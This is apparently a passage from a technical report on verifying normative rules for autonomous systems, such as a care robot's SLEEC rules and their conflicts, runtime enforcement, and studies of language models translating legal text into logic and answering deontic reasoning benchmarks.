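| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents | not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

R2 and R3 are the smoke and floor rules from the start of this report. They conflict if the user falls, does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later:

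| Minute | What happens | R3 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the user falls and does not assent | ban on calling begins | – |
| 1 | the smoke alarm sounds | ban in force | robot must call by minute 3 |
| 3 | – | ban in force | deadline passes |
| 4 | – | ban ends | too late |

The paper is inconsistent about the length of the ban. The rule and the timeline both use four minutes, but the text proposes to shorten the ban "from 3 minutes to 1 minute". With a four-minute ban, the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, whereas with a three-minute ban this happens only if it sounds within one minute. The text also describes a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad. After an alarm at minute 3, the robot could wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call before minute 5.

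A one-minute ban removes the conflict, because the robot always has at least a minute left to call. But it weakens the protection for the user, because once the minute is over, R3 no longer stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes, even if there is no smoke.

An exception for smoke would be more precise, but the language makes it awkward to write. Exceptions can mention only measures, and the smoke alarm is an event. The designer could add a measure for smoke. But under the semantics in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), the program tests a rule's exceptions at the moment of the trigger, so smoke that appears a minute after the fall would come too late to lift the ban. In defeasible deontic logic, ranking the smoke rule above the refusal settled the same conflict. SLEEC rules have no such ranking,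 although Calinescu and colleagues assume one when they describe the guardrails.

### Comparing rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues find such conflicts by turning each rule into a process, a formal description of the sequences of events that the rule allows. They use a notation called tock-CSP, in which the event "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker then runs two processes together and explores what can happen. With R2 and R3, it reaches a point where the ban forbids the call but the deadline lets no more time pass until the call is made. The sequence of events up to that point is a counterexample. The same method detects a redundant rule, one that an agent always obeys if it obeys the other rule in the pair.

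Getir Yaman and colleagues chose this notation because it also serves the fifth stage, in which a program compares the rules with a model of the robot. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the engineers let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The program finds a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five tocks, each marking one minute, occur between the fall and the call. R3 allows four minutes, so the engineers have to change the design.

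### Checking the whole set

Feng and colleagues instead check all the rules at once. They define the meaning of a rule set as all the histories that obey it. A history lists the events and the values of the measures at each point in time. They can then test for each kind of fault by checking which histories exist. They tried the method on 233 rules from nine projects, including the care robot, a forest drone and a system that monitors drivers' attention.

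| Fault | What the program looks for | Example | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | a situation that triggers a rule and leaves no way to obey the whole set | a fall without assent, then smoke | 20 |
| Redundancy | a rule that no history breaks while obeying the others | "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request", if the robot must signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal | 8 |
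| Over-restriction | a purpose that no permitted history achieves | staying with a fallen user for 30 minutes, if the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call | 2 |
| Insufficiency | a permitted history that contains a listed harm | patients can disconnect the sensors that monitor their health | 38 |

The curtain rule is redundant only because of two other rules together, so a comparison in pairs would miss it.

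To answer these questions, the program translates the rules into a version of first-order logic that can refer to events and their times. To test whether a rule is redundant, it searches for a history in which that rule is false and all the others are true. If no such history exists, the rule is redundant. According to *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025), the underlying checker, LEGOS, starts with a limited set of possible events, expands it step by step, and passes the resulting formulas to a standard solver.

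Conflicts are harder to detect because the program must find a situation in which every possible continuation breaks some rule. Feng and colleagues simplify the task by searching for a rule whose response is already blocked when its trigger occurs. This method finds only real conflicts, but it misses some.

The confirmed cases add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. Insufficiency also produced six false alarms because the teams had described some harms too broadly. Analyzing each project took less than 50 seconds.

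More than half of the faults were gaps, and the most common repair, at 60%, was to add a rule. This is a good reason to check more than consistency, since a rule set can be consistent and still have a gap. But the program can find a gap only if somebody has thought of the harm and written it down. The people who wrote and judged the rules also co-wrote the paper, but they did not build the tool. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, so a team that skipped this review would probably find more faults.

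### From a counterexample to a readable fix

When no suitable history exists, the solver produces a proof, and Feng and colleagues trace each step of it back to the words it came from, so that a lawyer can find out which rule to change without reading the solver's output. Suppose one rule requires B within 10 minutes of A, and another requires B within 20 minutes of A if a further condition holds. The proof that the second rule is redundant doesn't use the further condition, so the program highlights the trigger and the deadlines but not the condition. When a suitable history does exist, as with a gap, the program displays it as an example.

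The early displays showed too much, listing the value of every measure at every moment in projects that averaged 25 measures. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) shows only the measures that appear in the relevant rules. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each solved problems faster with the new version, but they used each version on different projects, and the new one also autocompleted their typing. For gaps, the new display lists existing rules about the same events, which helped when the list was short.

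The output of the pairwise comparison is even harder to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example in which one rule requires a call within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The model checker reports the conflict as a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of tocks.

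Their tool gives a language model this counterexample, the rules, their formal translation and a description of the robot. The language model fills in a template with the names of the conflicting rules, a scenario in plain English, the type of error and two suggested repairs, each with a justification. The user edits the rules and runs the model checker again.

Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair rule sets with four deliberate faults, with a limit of 25 minutes:

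| Rule set | Language model | Faults repaired | Time | Runs of the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Care robot | no | 2 of 4 | limit reached | 6 |
| Forest drone | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Forest drone | no | 2 of 4 | limit reached | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the tool reduced both the time and the number of runs per repair by 63%. This is a rough estimate because the study had only two groups. Both groups used the tool first, then worked without it on the other rule set, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

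Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax. Running the checker again protects against syntax errors and repairs that leave the conflict in place, but it cannot show whether a repair is good. In the example about falls, deleting either the rule that requires the call or the rule that forbids it would remove the conflict, but the results would be very different for someone who has fallen.

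### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, described a program that applies such rules while a robot is operating. Their robot helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet. It has nine rules, in a slightly different syntax that can also delay a response or limit a rule to a certain context, such as mealtimes. The program works in a loop:

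1. It converts sensor data into conditions, such as "the room is too warm".
2. It evaluates the rules and works out which obligations apply.
3. It turns these obligations into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

The rules are separate from the rest of the robot's software, so an operator can replace them without stopping the robot. The designer also lists obligations that exclude each other, such as opening and closing the same door. This list provides a check for conflicts that the plain translation into logic lacks.

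Each part of a rule has labels for the values it serves or sacrifices. For example, a rule that a robot must not wake a patient for a meal during REM sleep puts the patient's dignity before the benefit of eating on time. With these labels, the robot could explain which rule it followed and what the rule is for.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program with 750 random combinations of conditions, and it produced the expected obligations every time. The program took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. They then ran 5,500 tests on 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but averaged 15 milliseconds or less for rule sets as large as those in real projects. These times are short enough for a robot that talks to patients and serves meals.

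These tests used simulated conditions. A humanoid robot also carried out one of the rules in a demonstration, but its software did not yet support delays or deadlines. A care robot whose main duties are to call within two or four minutes would need that support.

The tests could not reveal a mistake in the rules, because the expected obligations came from the same rules. One rule, as printed, concerns a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot should ask for the patient's consent to leave the door open, unless it has not asked yet, in which case it should do nothing. A robot that followed this rule literally would never ask, because at the start it has not asked yet. The exception was probably meant for a robot that has already asked.

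Another rule contains a chain of exceptions. After a break, the robot shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants, and if the patient also has physical problems, it stops the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only if the conditions for the earlier ones are met, so a patient who has finished every repetition but is now in pain gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues intended the robot to check for physical problems only after encouragement, to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. That may be reasonable, but a nurse reading the rule might well expect any physical problem to stop the session. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics who had published on SLEEC. A review by nurses and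 patients would better test whether people's understanding of the rules matches what the program does.

### When assent is a poor proxy

A robot can follow its rules exactly and still fail to respect the value they are meant to protect. The care robot's rules use spoken assent as a proxy for autonomy, so an unconscious user counts as not assenting. R3 then forbids the robot from calling for help, even though the user has made no choice to respect.

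Calinescu and colleagues raise this problem and treat it as over-restriction, because no permitted history includes a call for an unresponsive user. However, the ban in R3 ends after four minutes, so the rules are over-restrictive only if the robot's purpose is to call within that time. They propose a new measure, userResponsive, so that the ban applies only when the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot could test responsiveness by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

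This is a good repair for the case of the unconscious user. It also shows that a formal check can expose a bad proxy, provided somebody has written down the purpose the proxy defeats. But a measure is supposed to have a value immediately, and the new one requires asking a question and waiting for an answer. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a guardrail for the revised rule that blocks the call unless the user assents or a more urgent trigger, such as smoke, applies. Taken literally, it would again leave the unconscious user without help.

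Responsiveness is also only a proxy. A deaf user may not answer, and the robot would then make an unnecessary call, but that is at least a safe mistake. A user who has just hit their head may say "no" clearly without understanding the question. The revised rule treats this as a refusal, even though the robot is meant for people with mild cognitive impairments. The designer could add a measure for confusion, but it would be harder to build and would raise the question of when a robot may overrule someone it classifies as confused.

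Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They call for methods that help people agree on which values take priority and when a rule set is good enough to use.

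## Translating legal and everyday text into formal rules with language models

Most of the rules that robots and companies must follow already exist as laws, codes of practice and manuals, few of which are written in a controlled language. Someone has to formalise these texts before a program can reason with them, and an experienced coder encodes only about four to five pages of law a day. A language model can produce a draft in seconds, but a person still has to find its mistakes.

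### Experts who disagree

Before today's language models existed, Dragoni, Villata and colleagues combined several conventional language-processing tools to extract rules automatically from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Their system produced 41 rules, and 24 of them fully matched one of the 36 rules that experts had written. A person would still have had to check the other 17 and write any missing rules.

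Such comparisons assume that the experts' version is the right one. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe an experiment that casts doubt on this. Three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, first independently and then after agreeing on a common set of terms:

| | Each coder chose the terms | Coders agreed on the terms first |
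|---|---|---|
| Terms with the same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules with the same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

Even with a shared vocabulary, the coders agreed on about half of the rules at best. So when a language model's rule differs from an expert's, the model may have made a mistake or produced another reasonable reading. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can settle which reading is authentic, and courts consider only the provisions that someone disputes.

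In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues translate fragments of legal text into rules and test the rules on example scenarios. Two coders who chose different terms can both pass such a test if their rules give the right answers.

### A complaints code as defeasible rules

Horner and colleagues returned to the telecommunications code and asked language models to translate its clauses on complaint handling into defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. The figures below come from a revised version of their study. They cut the text into short snippets, tested the models on 22 of them, and used 44 others for fine-tuning.

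In the basic version, the model received one snippet at a time, with three worked examples and instructions to take four steps:

1. Define the atoms, which are the basic statements that the rules will use.
2. Work out which statements are conditions and which are conclusions.
3. Decide whether each conclusion is an obligation, a permission or a prohibition.
4. Write the rules.

For example, one clause requires a company to tell customers how it has resolved their complaint. One of the worked examples translates it as:

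- complaint(X), resolution(X) ⇒ₒ informResolution(X)

The researchers compared this method with several others: giving the model all the snippets at once, fine-tuning GPT-4o on the training snippets, and splitting the task between two models, one to choose the atoms and one to write the rules. The table compares some of the results with 52 rules that experts wrote. Precision is the share of generated rules that fully match one of the experts' rules, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that have a match.

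| Method and model | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet at a time, o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| One snippet at a time, GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| All snippets at once, GPT-4o | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, best version | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| Two stages, DeepSeek-R1 for both | 44 | 27 | 61% | 52% |

Dragoni and colleagues' system had a precision of 59% and a recall of 67%, but they counted only 36 expert rules in the same clauses, so the figures are not directly comparable. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

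Giving GPT-4o all the snippets at once raised its precision, but the model also merged facts that belonged in separate rules and left out detail. Fine-tuning worked best with a single pass through the training data. Further passes made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted the 44 training snippets. The two-stage method did no better than the basic one, and the choice of model for the second stage made little difference. Horner and colleagues infer that most of the two-stage method's errors came from the choice of atoms.

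The models correctly labelled every rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition, including rules that the experts had not written. They were much worse at using the same name for the same thing. Where the experts always wrote "resolvable15Days", the models wrote "resolveIn15Days", "resolvedBy15Days" or "cannotResolveIn15Days" in different snippets. A theorem prover treats these four names as unrelated statements, so a fact recorded under one name will not trigger a rule that uses another.

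References between clauses failed for the same reason. One clause allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created an atom for "the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but when they translated clause 8.2.1(c), they wrote no rule that could make this atom true. The rule about closing complaints is correct when read alone, but its compliance condition can never be met.

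Giving a model a list of the names it had already used increased reuse, but the models also applied old names where they did not belong, and the translations got worse. Horner and colleagues suggest supplying only the most relevant names, or adding a step that merges similar ones.

Exceptions are another weak point. One worked example in the prompt translates a ban on disclosing personal information, except as required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman or with the customer's consent, into three rules. The first forbids disclosure, the second requires it if the ombudsman requests the information, and the third permits it if the customer consents. The translation doesn't rank these rules, so if the ombudsman requests the information, the first two conflict and a defeasible prover will derive neither duty. The company then has no answer about whether to disclose. The study left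 out priorities between rules because they rarely occurred in the data, but a robot whose rules contain many exceptions would need them.

Some of the supposed errors were improvements. The code requires a company to explain its internal procedures to customers who are unhappy with its timeframes or want their complaint treated as urgent. The experts had encoded only the first condition. Some models encoded both and scored lower on precision because the extra rules had no match in the experts' version.

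### From a description to event-calculus rules

A complaints code mostly states what a company must do in a given situation. To monitor whether agents comply over time, a program also needs rules for when each duty starts and stops. Kouvaras and colleagues developed a method called genRTEC, published in September 2026, in which a language model writes such rules for the Run-Time Event Calculus. The prompts come in a fixed order:

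1. An explanation of the language's basic formulas.
2. The grammar of its rules, with worked examples.
3. A list of the events that can occur in the application, and any background facts.
4. A description in English of one fluent at a time, which the model translates into rules.

The first two steps are the same for every application, and the model gets no feedback on its answers. Kouvaras and colleagues found that it helps to number the alternatives in a description and to warn the model about terms that will be defined later. In their debate protocol, for instance, whether a speaker holds a premise depends on which moves are objectionable. That depends on which moves are proper, which in turn depends on the premises the speaker holds. Without a warning, models tended to write inconsistent rules for such circular definitions.

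Tests of the method covered seven applications: negotiation, voting, debate, ship monitoring, public transport, surveillance video and clinical guidelines. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each translated every application five times. The handwritten versions contained between 9 and 32 rules.

To measure accuracy, Kouvaras and colleagues ran the generated and handwritten rules on the same data and compared the periods during which each fluent held. They used the f1-score, which combines precision and recall and is perfect only if the two sets of periods are identical. There was no data for the clinical guidelines. In each of the other six applications, at least one model had a perfect or almost perfect score. Claude scored perfectly on negotiation, voting, public transport and surveillance, and GPT-5 did so on debate.

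This is a strong result, but the best model varied between applications, and a designer who has no handwritten rules to compare with cannot tell which model got it right. The descriptions were also far more precise than most laws. The researchers already knew what the rules should be, and they described each fluent by stating what starts it, what ends it or what must be true while it holds. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can translate a careful specification, and somebody still has to write that specification when the source is a vague clause.

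Memorisation is a smaller worry. Handwritten rules for five of the applications were already public, so the models may have seen them during training. But the researchers wrote the rules for debate and clinical guidelines themselves and kept them private, and the models did well on these too.

Two of the errors are worth examining because they are so easy to overlook. In the debate protocol, a speaker can concede a point. The description states that the concession takes effect provided that (1) it is not objectionable, or (2) no agent objects to it. The correct translation has two rules, one for each alternative. Claude sometimes wrote a single rule that required both:

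| Is the concession objectionable? | Does anyone object? | Correct rules | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | takes effect | takes effect |
| no | yes | takes effect | no effect |
| yes | no | takes effect | no effect |
| yes | yes | no effect | no effect |

The two versions give different results in half the cases. Testing the rule only on an ordinary concession and a clearly improper one (the first and last rows) would show no difference. The faulty rules also ran faster, because the program had fewer premises to track.

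The other error was in the voting protocol. The program records each member's vote on a motion and should clear it when a new round begins. Gemini wrote the rules for recording votes but left out the rule for clearing them, so old votes persist by inertia. If the committee votes on the same motion again, a member who says nothing still counts as voting the way they did before, which could change the result.

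An omission of this kind would be just as serious for the care robot. Suppose a model translated the floor rule but left out the line that ends the duty to call when a user refuses help. The robot would behave correctly after every fall until a user refused help, and would then call anyway.

### Twenty rulings about a white line

Neither of these methods adds much information that the text leaves unstated. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) try to add such information in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. They collected 20 rules about the solid white line on roads from German court decisions, including one on whether a vehicle's cargo may stick out over the line. The output is in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules.

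Their prompt guides the model through four stages. First, the model identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, whether this is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and what background facts the rule depends on. Second, it describes the scene in ordinary English, including details that any driver would take for granted, such as that the line separates traffic going in opposite directions. Third, it writes the Prolog rule. Finally, it puts everything into a standard format with a short explanation of how the rule relates to the text.

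The researchers compared the four-stage prompt with two simpler prompts, each with 19 worked examples. One used the original wording, and the other a version rewritten in a style close to Logical English, a controlled language. All three used GPT-4.1 and a list of 60 ready-made predicates. The four-stage prompt had no worked examples yet produced 15 correct translations, compared with 12 from the original wording and 11 from the rewritten version.

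The test covered only 20 rules, so it is weak evidence that the extra stages help. The four-stage prompt succeeded on four rules where the simpler prompt failed with the original wording, and failed on one where the simpler prompt succeeded. The rewritten version's low score is also not evidence against controlled languages, because the rewriting did not follow Logical English's grammar and a language model did the translation instead of a parser.

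The simpler prompt with the original wording turned "or" into "and" in a rule about a lane for traffic "travelling straight ahead or turning left", as Claude did in the debate protocol. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because none represented how the narrow lane leads to the ban. All three also failed on two rules that do not tell a driver to do or avoid anything. Under one, crossing the line does not violate a separate ban on overtaking. The other allows a pedestrian crossing the road to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane.

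Even a good translation can depend on a detail that is easy to miss. The first rule in the set forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane to overtake when there is a solid white line. The researchers rated the four-stage version of this rule as one of its three best. Slightly simplified, it is:

- prohibited(overtake(D, V)) ← driving_on(D, L₁) ∧ driving_on(V, L₁) ∧ oncoming_lane(L₂, L₁) ∧ solid_white_line_between(L₁, L₂) ∧ do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L₂))

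The second condition requires the other vehicle, V, to be driving in the lane, which the English rule does not require. If the car's software does not count a stationary vehicle as driving, the formal rule will not forbid the car from crossing the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left. The courts do forbid this, in a ruling two places further down the list.

Zin and colleagues also found limits that better prompting may not remove. The model translated vague expressions into predicates such as "safe_distance", but a car needs a distance in metres, which the text does not provide. Rules like "stop until the light turns green" became permanent prohibitions because ordinary Prolog has no built-in way to represent time. Zin and colleagues suggest combining Prolog with the event calculus. The model also captured many individual exceptions but did not reliably establish which of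 two conflicting rules has priority.

### Rules that look alike and behave differently

Kouvaras and colleagues measured how closely the translations resembled an expert's, as well as the f1-score. Their similarity measure pairs each generated rule with a handwritten one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then compares the conditions of each pair in the same way. The result, between 0 and 1, gives a rough idea of how much editing a draft needs, but it is a poor predictor of what the rules will do.

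Some of GPT-5's rules for the status of a motion looked wrong but still worked. When a member seconds a motion, its status changes from "proposed" to "voting". GPT-5 sometimes wrote one rule to start the new status and another to end the old one. The second rule is unnecessary because the Run-Time Event Calculus ends the old status automatically. The extra rules lowered the similarity score but changed nothing else.

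Gemini's missing rule is the opposite case. The handwritten voting protocol has 15 rules, so a version that lacks one can be almost identical to the original but get the outcome of a vote wrong.

The f1-score avoids this problem but can understate how well a program tracks when duties begin and end. In the negotiation protocol, a customer who agrees a contract becomes obliged to send a payment order to a server. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes wrongly included the merchant's name in the formula for this duty. The duty still began and ended at the right times, but the formula no longer had the same form as the handwritten one, so the evaluation could not match them and the f1-score fell sharply. The mistake still mattered, because the program had to go through every combination of customer and merchant, which made it much slower, and any other program that looked for the duty in its original form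 would not find it.

The f1-score also depends on the data. If no committee in the records ever votes twice on the same motion, the missing rule does not lower the score. *ArgGYM* (2026), a set of reasoning tests published in September, is stricter and counts a translation as correct only if it is behaviourally equivalent to the reference version. That is the right standard, but a designer translating a new text has no reference version to compare against.

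A human reviewer should therefore spend less time reading the formulas and more time running them. The errors described above suggest which scenarios to try:

| Feature of the text | Scenario to run |
|---|---|
| "or" between two conditions | make each condition true without the other |
| something that starts, such as a duty or a vote | end it, then go through the whole process a second time |
| a reference to another clause | comply with that clause and see whether the reference becomes true |
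| an exception | trigger the rule and its exception together |
| "until", or a deadline | check just before and just after the change |
| an ordinary word used as a predicate, such as "driving" | try a borderline case, such as a car that has stopped |

The reviewer should write down the expected result before running the program, based on the legal text and not on the formulas, which were the source in the tests of the rehabilitation robot. A lawyer should probably do this part of the work, and does not need to be able to read Prolog to do it.

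A program can also help find the scenarios by searching for a situation in which two models' translations of the same text give different results. The checker that Feng and colleagues built for SLEEC rules could do this with its redundancy test. Two rules are equivalent if each is redundant given the other. If they are not equivalent, the checker displays a history that obeys one and breaks the other, and the reviewer only has to decide which result the text supports. This would not reveal a mistake that both models make, such as confusing "or" with "and", which has turned up in two separate studies.

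### Asking for the answer instead of the rules

A designer could also skip the translation, give a language model the rules in English and ask what they require in a given case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) compares the two approaches on a benchmark of 6,232 questions about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each question comes with the relevant rules and the facts of the case. The model either answers directly or writes a Prolog program that computes the answer.

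The main results are for a smaller selection of hard questions. The table shows the best score among eight general-purpose models for each approach. For taxes owed and baggage fees, the score is the percentage of answers correct to within a dollar. For the yes-or-no questions, it is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers.

| Subject | Hard questions | Best direct score | Best score with Prolog |
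|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44.4 (o3) |
| Tax rules, yes or no | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 37.8 (o3) | 90.8 (o3) |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |
| Immigration appeals, yes or no | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |

The paper's abstract emphasises the low scores, 44.4% for tax owed and 46.6 for housing (46.8 in the full results). But translation clearly succeeded on baggage fees. Airline policies consist of explicit limits and charges, which a program adds up more reliably than a language model does. Direct answers did better on immigration appeals, which require weighing several legal criteria that are hard to express as exact conditions.

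Most of the other differences are uncertain because the question sets are small. With 35 questions, the 95% confidence interval for o3's 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret because Dou and colleagues selected difficult questions. Random guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, higher than any model scored on housing law. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores reflect the state of the art no later than early 2026.

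The prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. When the prompt included example programs, o3's score rose from 18.5 to 90.8 on baggage fees but fell from 44.4 to 15.2 on tax owed. Training helped with some subjects and not others. After several rounds of training, Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, improved from 15.9 to 60.4 on baggage fees with examples in the prompt, but stayed below 10 on tax owed.

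Dou and colleagues also examined the questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in every attempt to write a program. In housing law, the program applied the wrong rule in more than 90% of these failures. In the questions about tax owed, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as a taxpayer's filing status. For baggage fees, it was a mistake in arithmetic or in a threshold. Programming bugs were rare except in immigration cases. The main difficulty was thus understanding the law and the case, which a better prover would not fix.

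Translation made some errors easier to notice, because some of the faulty Prolog programs would not run, whereas a wrong direct answer looks like a right one. But most of the faulty programs ran normally and gave a wrong answer.

A right answer does not guarantee a right program either. Language models also wrote the benchmark's reference program for each question, and the researchers accepted a program if it ran without errors and its answer matched the known one. On a yes-or-no question, a program that misreads the law will match about half the time by chance. This matters little for scoring answers, but anyone who used the reference programs as explanations could cite the wrong rule.

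The comparison also puts translation at a greater disadvantage than a real project would. In DeonticBench, the model translates the rules afresh for every question, and nobody reviews the result. A robot's designer would translate each rule once, test it and then use it thousands of times. A mistake in the formula would affect every use, but the designer could find it and correct it permanently. When a model answers directly, there is no formula to correct, and the model may misread a rule that it previously read correctly.

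Direct answers can also be mostly right but useless in practice, since a robot that gets one duty wrong may do the wrong thing even if it knows the rest. One test in *ArgGYM* requires a model to determine the status of several claims at once. Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit, but only 35.8% of its answers were completely correct. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash did about the same, with 89.7 and 34.2%. On the higher levels of the test, 11 to 15, Qwen's partial-credit score was still 84.5, but the share of completely correct answers fell to 10%.

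### Which cases could break the rule?

Language models also show a more specific weakness on much simpler questions. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, March 2026) uses the Wason selection task, a classic psychological puzzle. One rule in the study is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." Each of four cards describes a different nurse and shows only one fact: blood, no blood, gloves, or no gloves. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to find out whether any of the nurses has broken the rule.

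The answer is "blood" and "no gloves", because a nurse who wears gloves or has spilled no blood cannot have broken the rule. People find this fairly easy when the rule is a norm, but fewer than 10% usually get it right when the rule is an arbitrary one about numbers and letters.

Abe and colleagues wrote 160 such problems, half with norms and half with arbitrary descriptive rules, and gave them to nine open-weight models. Every model did better on the norms, by between 5 and 41 percentage points. With no examples in the prompt, the scores were:

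| Model | Norms | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the simple norms were already easy for them. The word "must" could explain the difference between the columns, but familiar content could explain it equally well. The norms made sense, like the one about gloves, whereas the descriptive rules paired unrelated things.

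The weaker models' errors showed what psychologists call matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions and to overlook negation. When the rule was a prohibition, such as that the nurse must not wear gloves, Llama always chose the card for the violation, "gloves". When the rule was that the nurse must do something, it chose the card for the omission only 47.5% of the time. The smaller gpt-oss-20b showed the same bias, choosing the violation card 92.5% of the time for prohibitions and 47.5% for obligations.

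This is a reason to be cautious about asking a small model to draft the test scenarios for a set of rules. It may suggest many cases in which the robot does something forbidden, and too few in which it fails to do something required. If a care robot's most important duty is to make a phone call, the missing scenarios would be those in which it fails to make the call.
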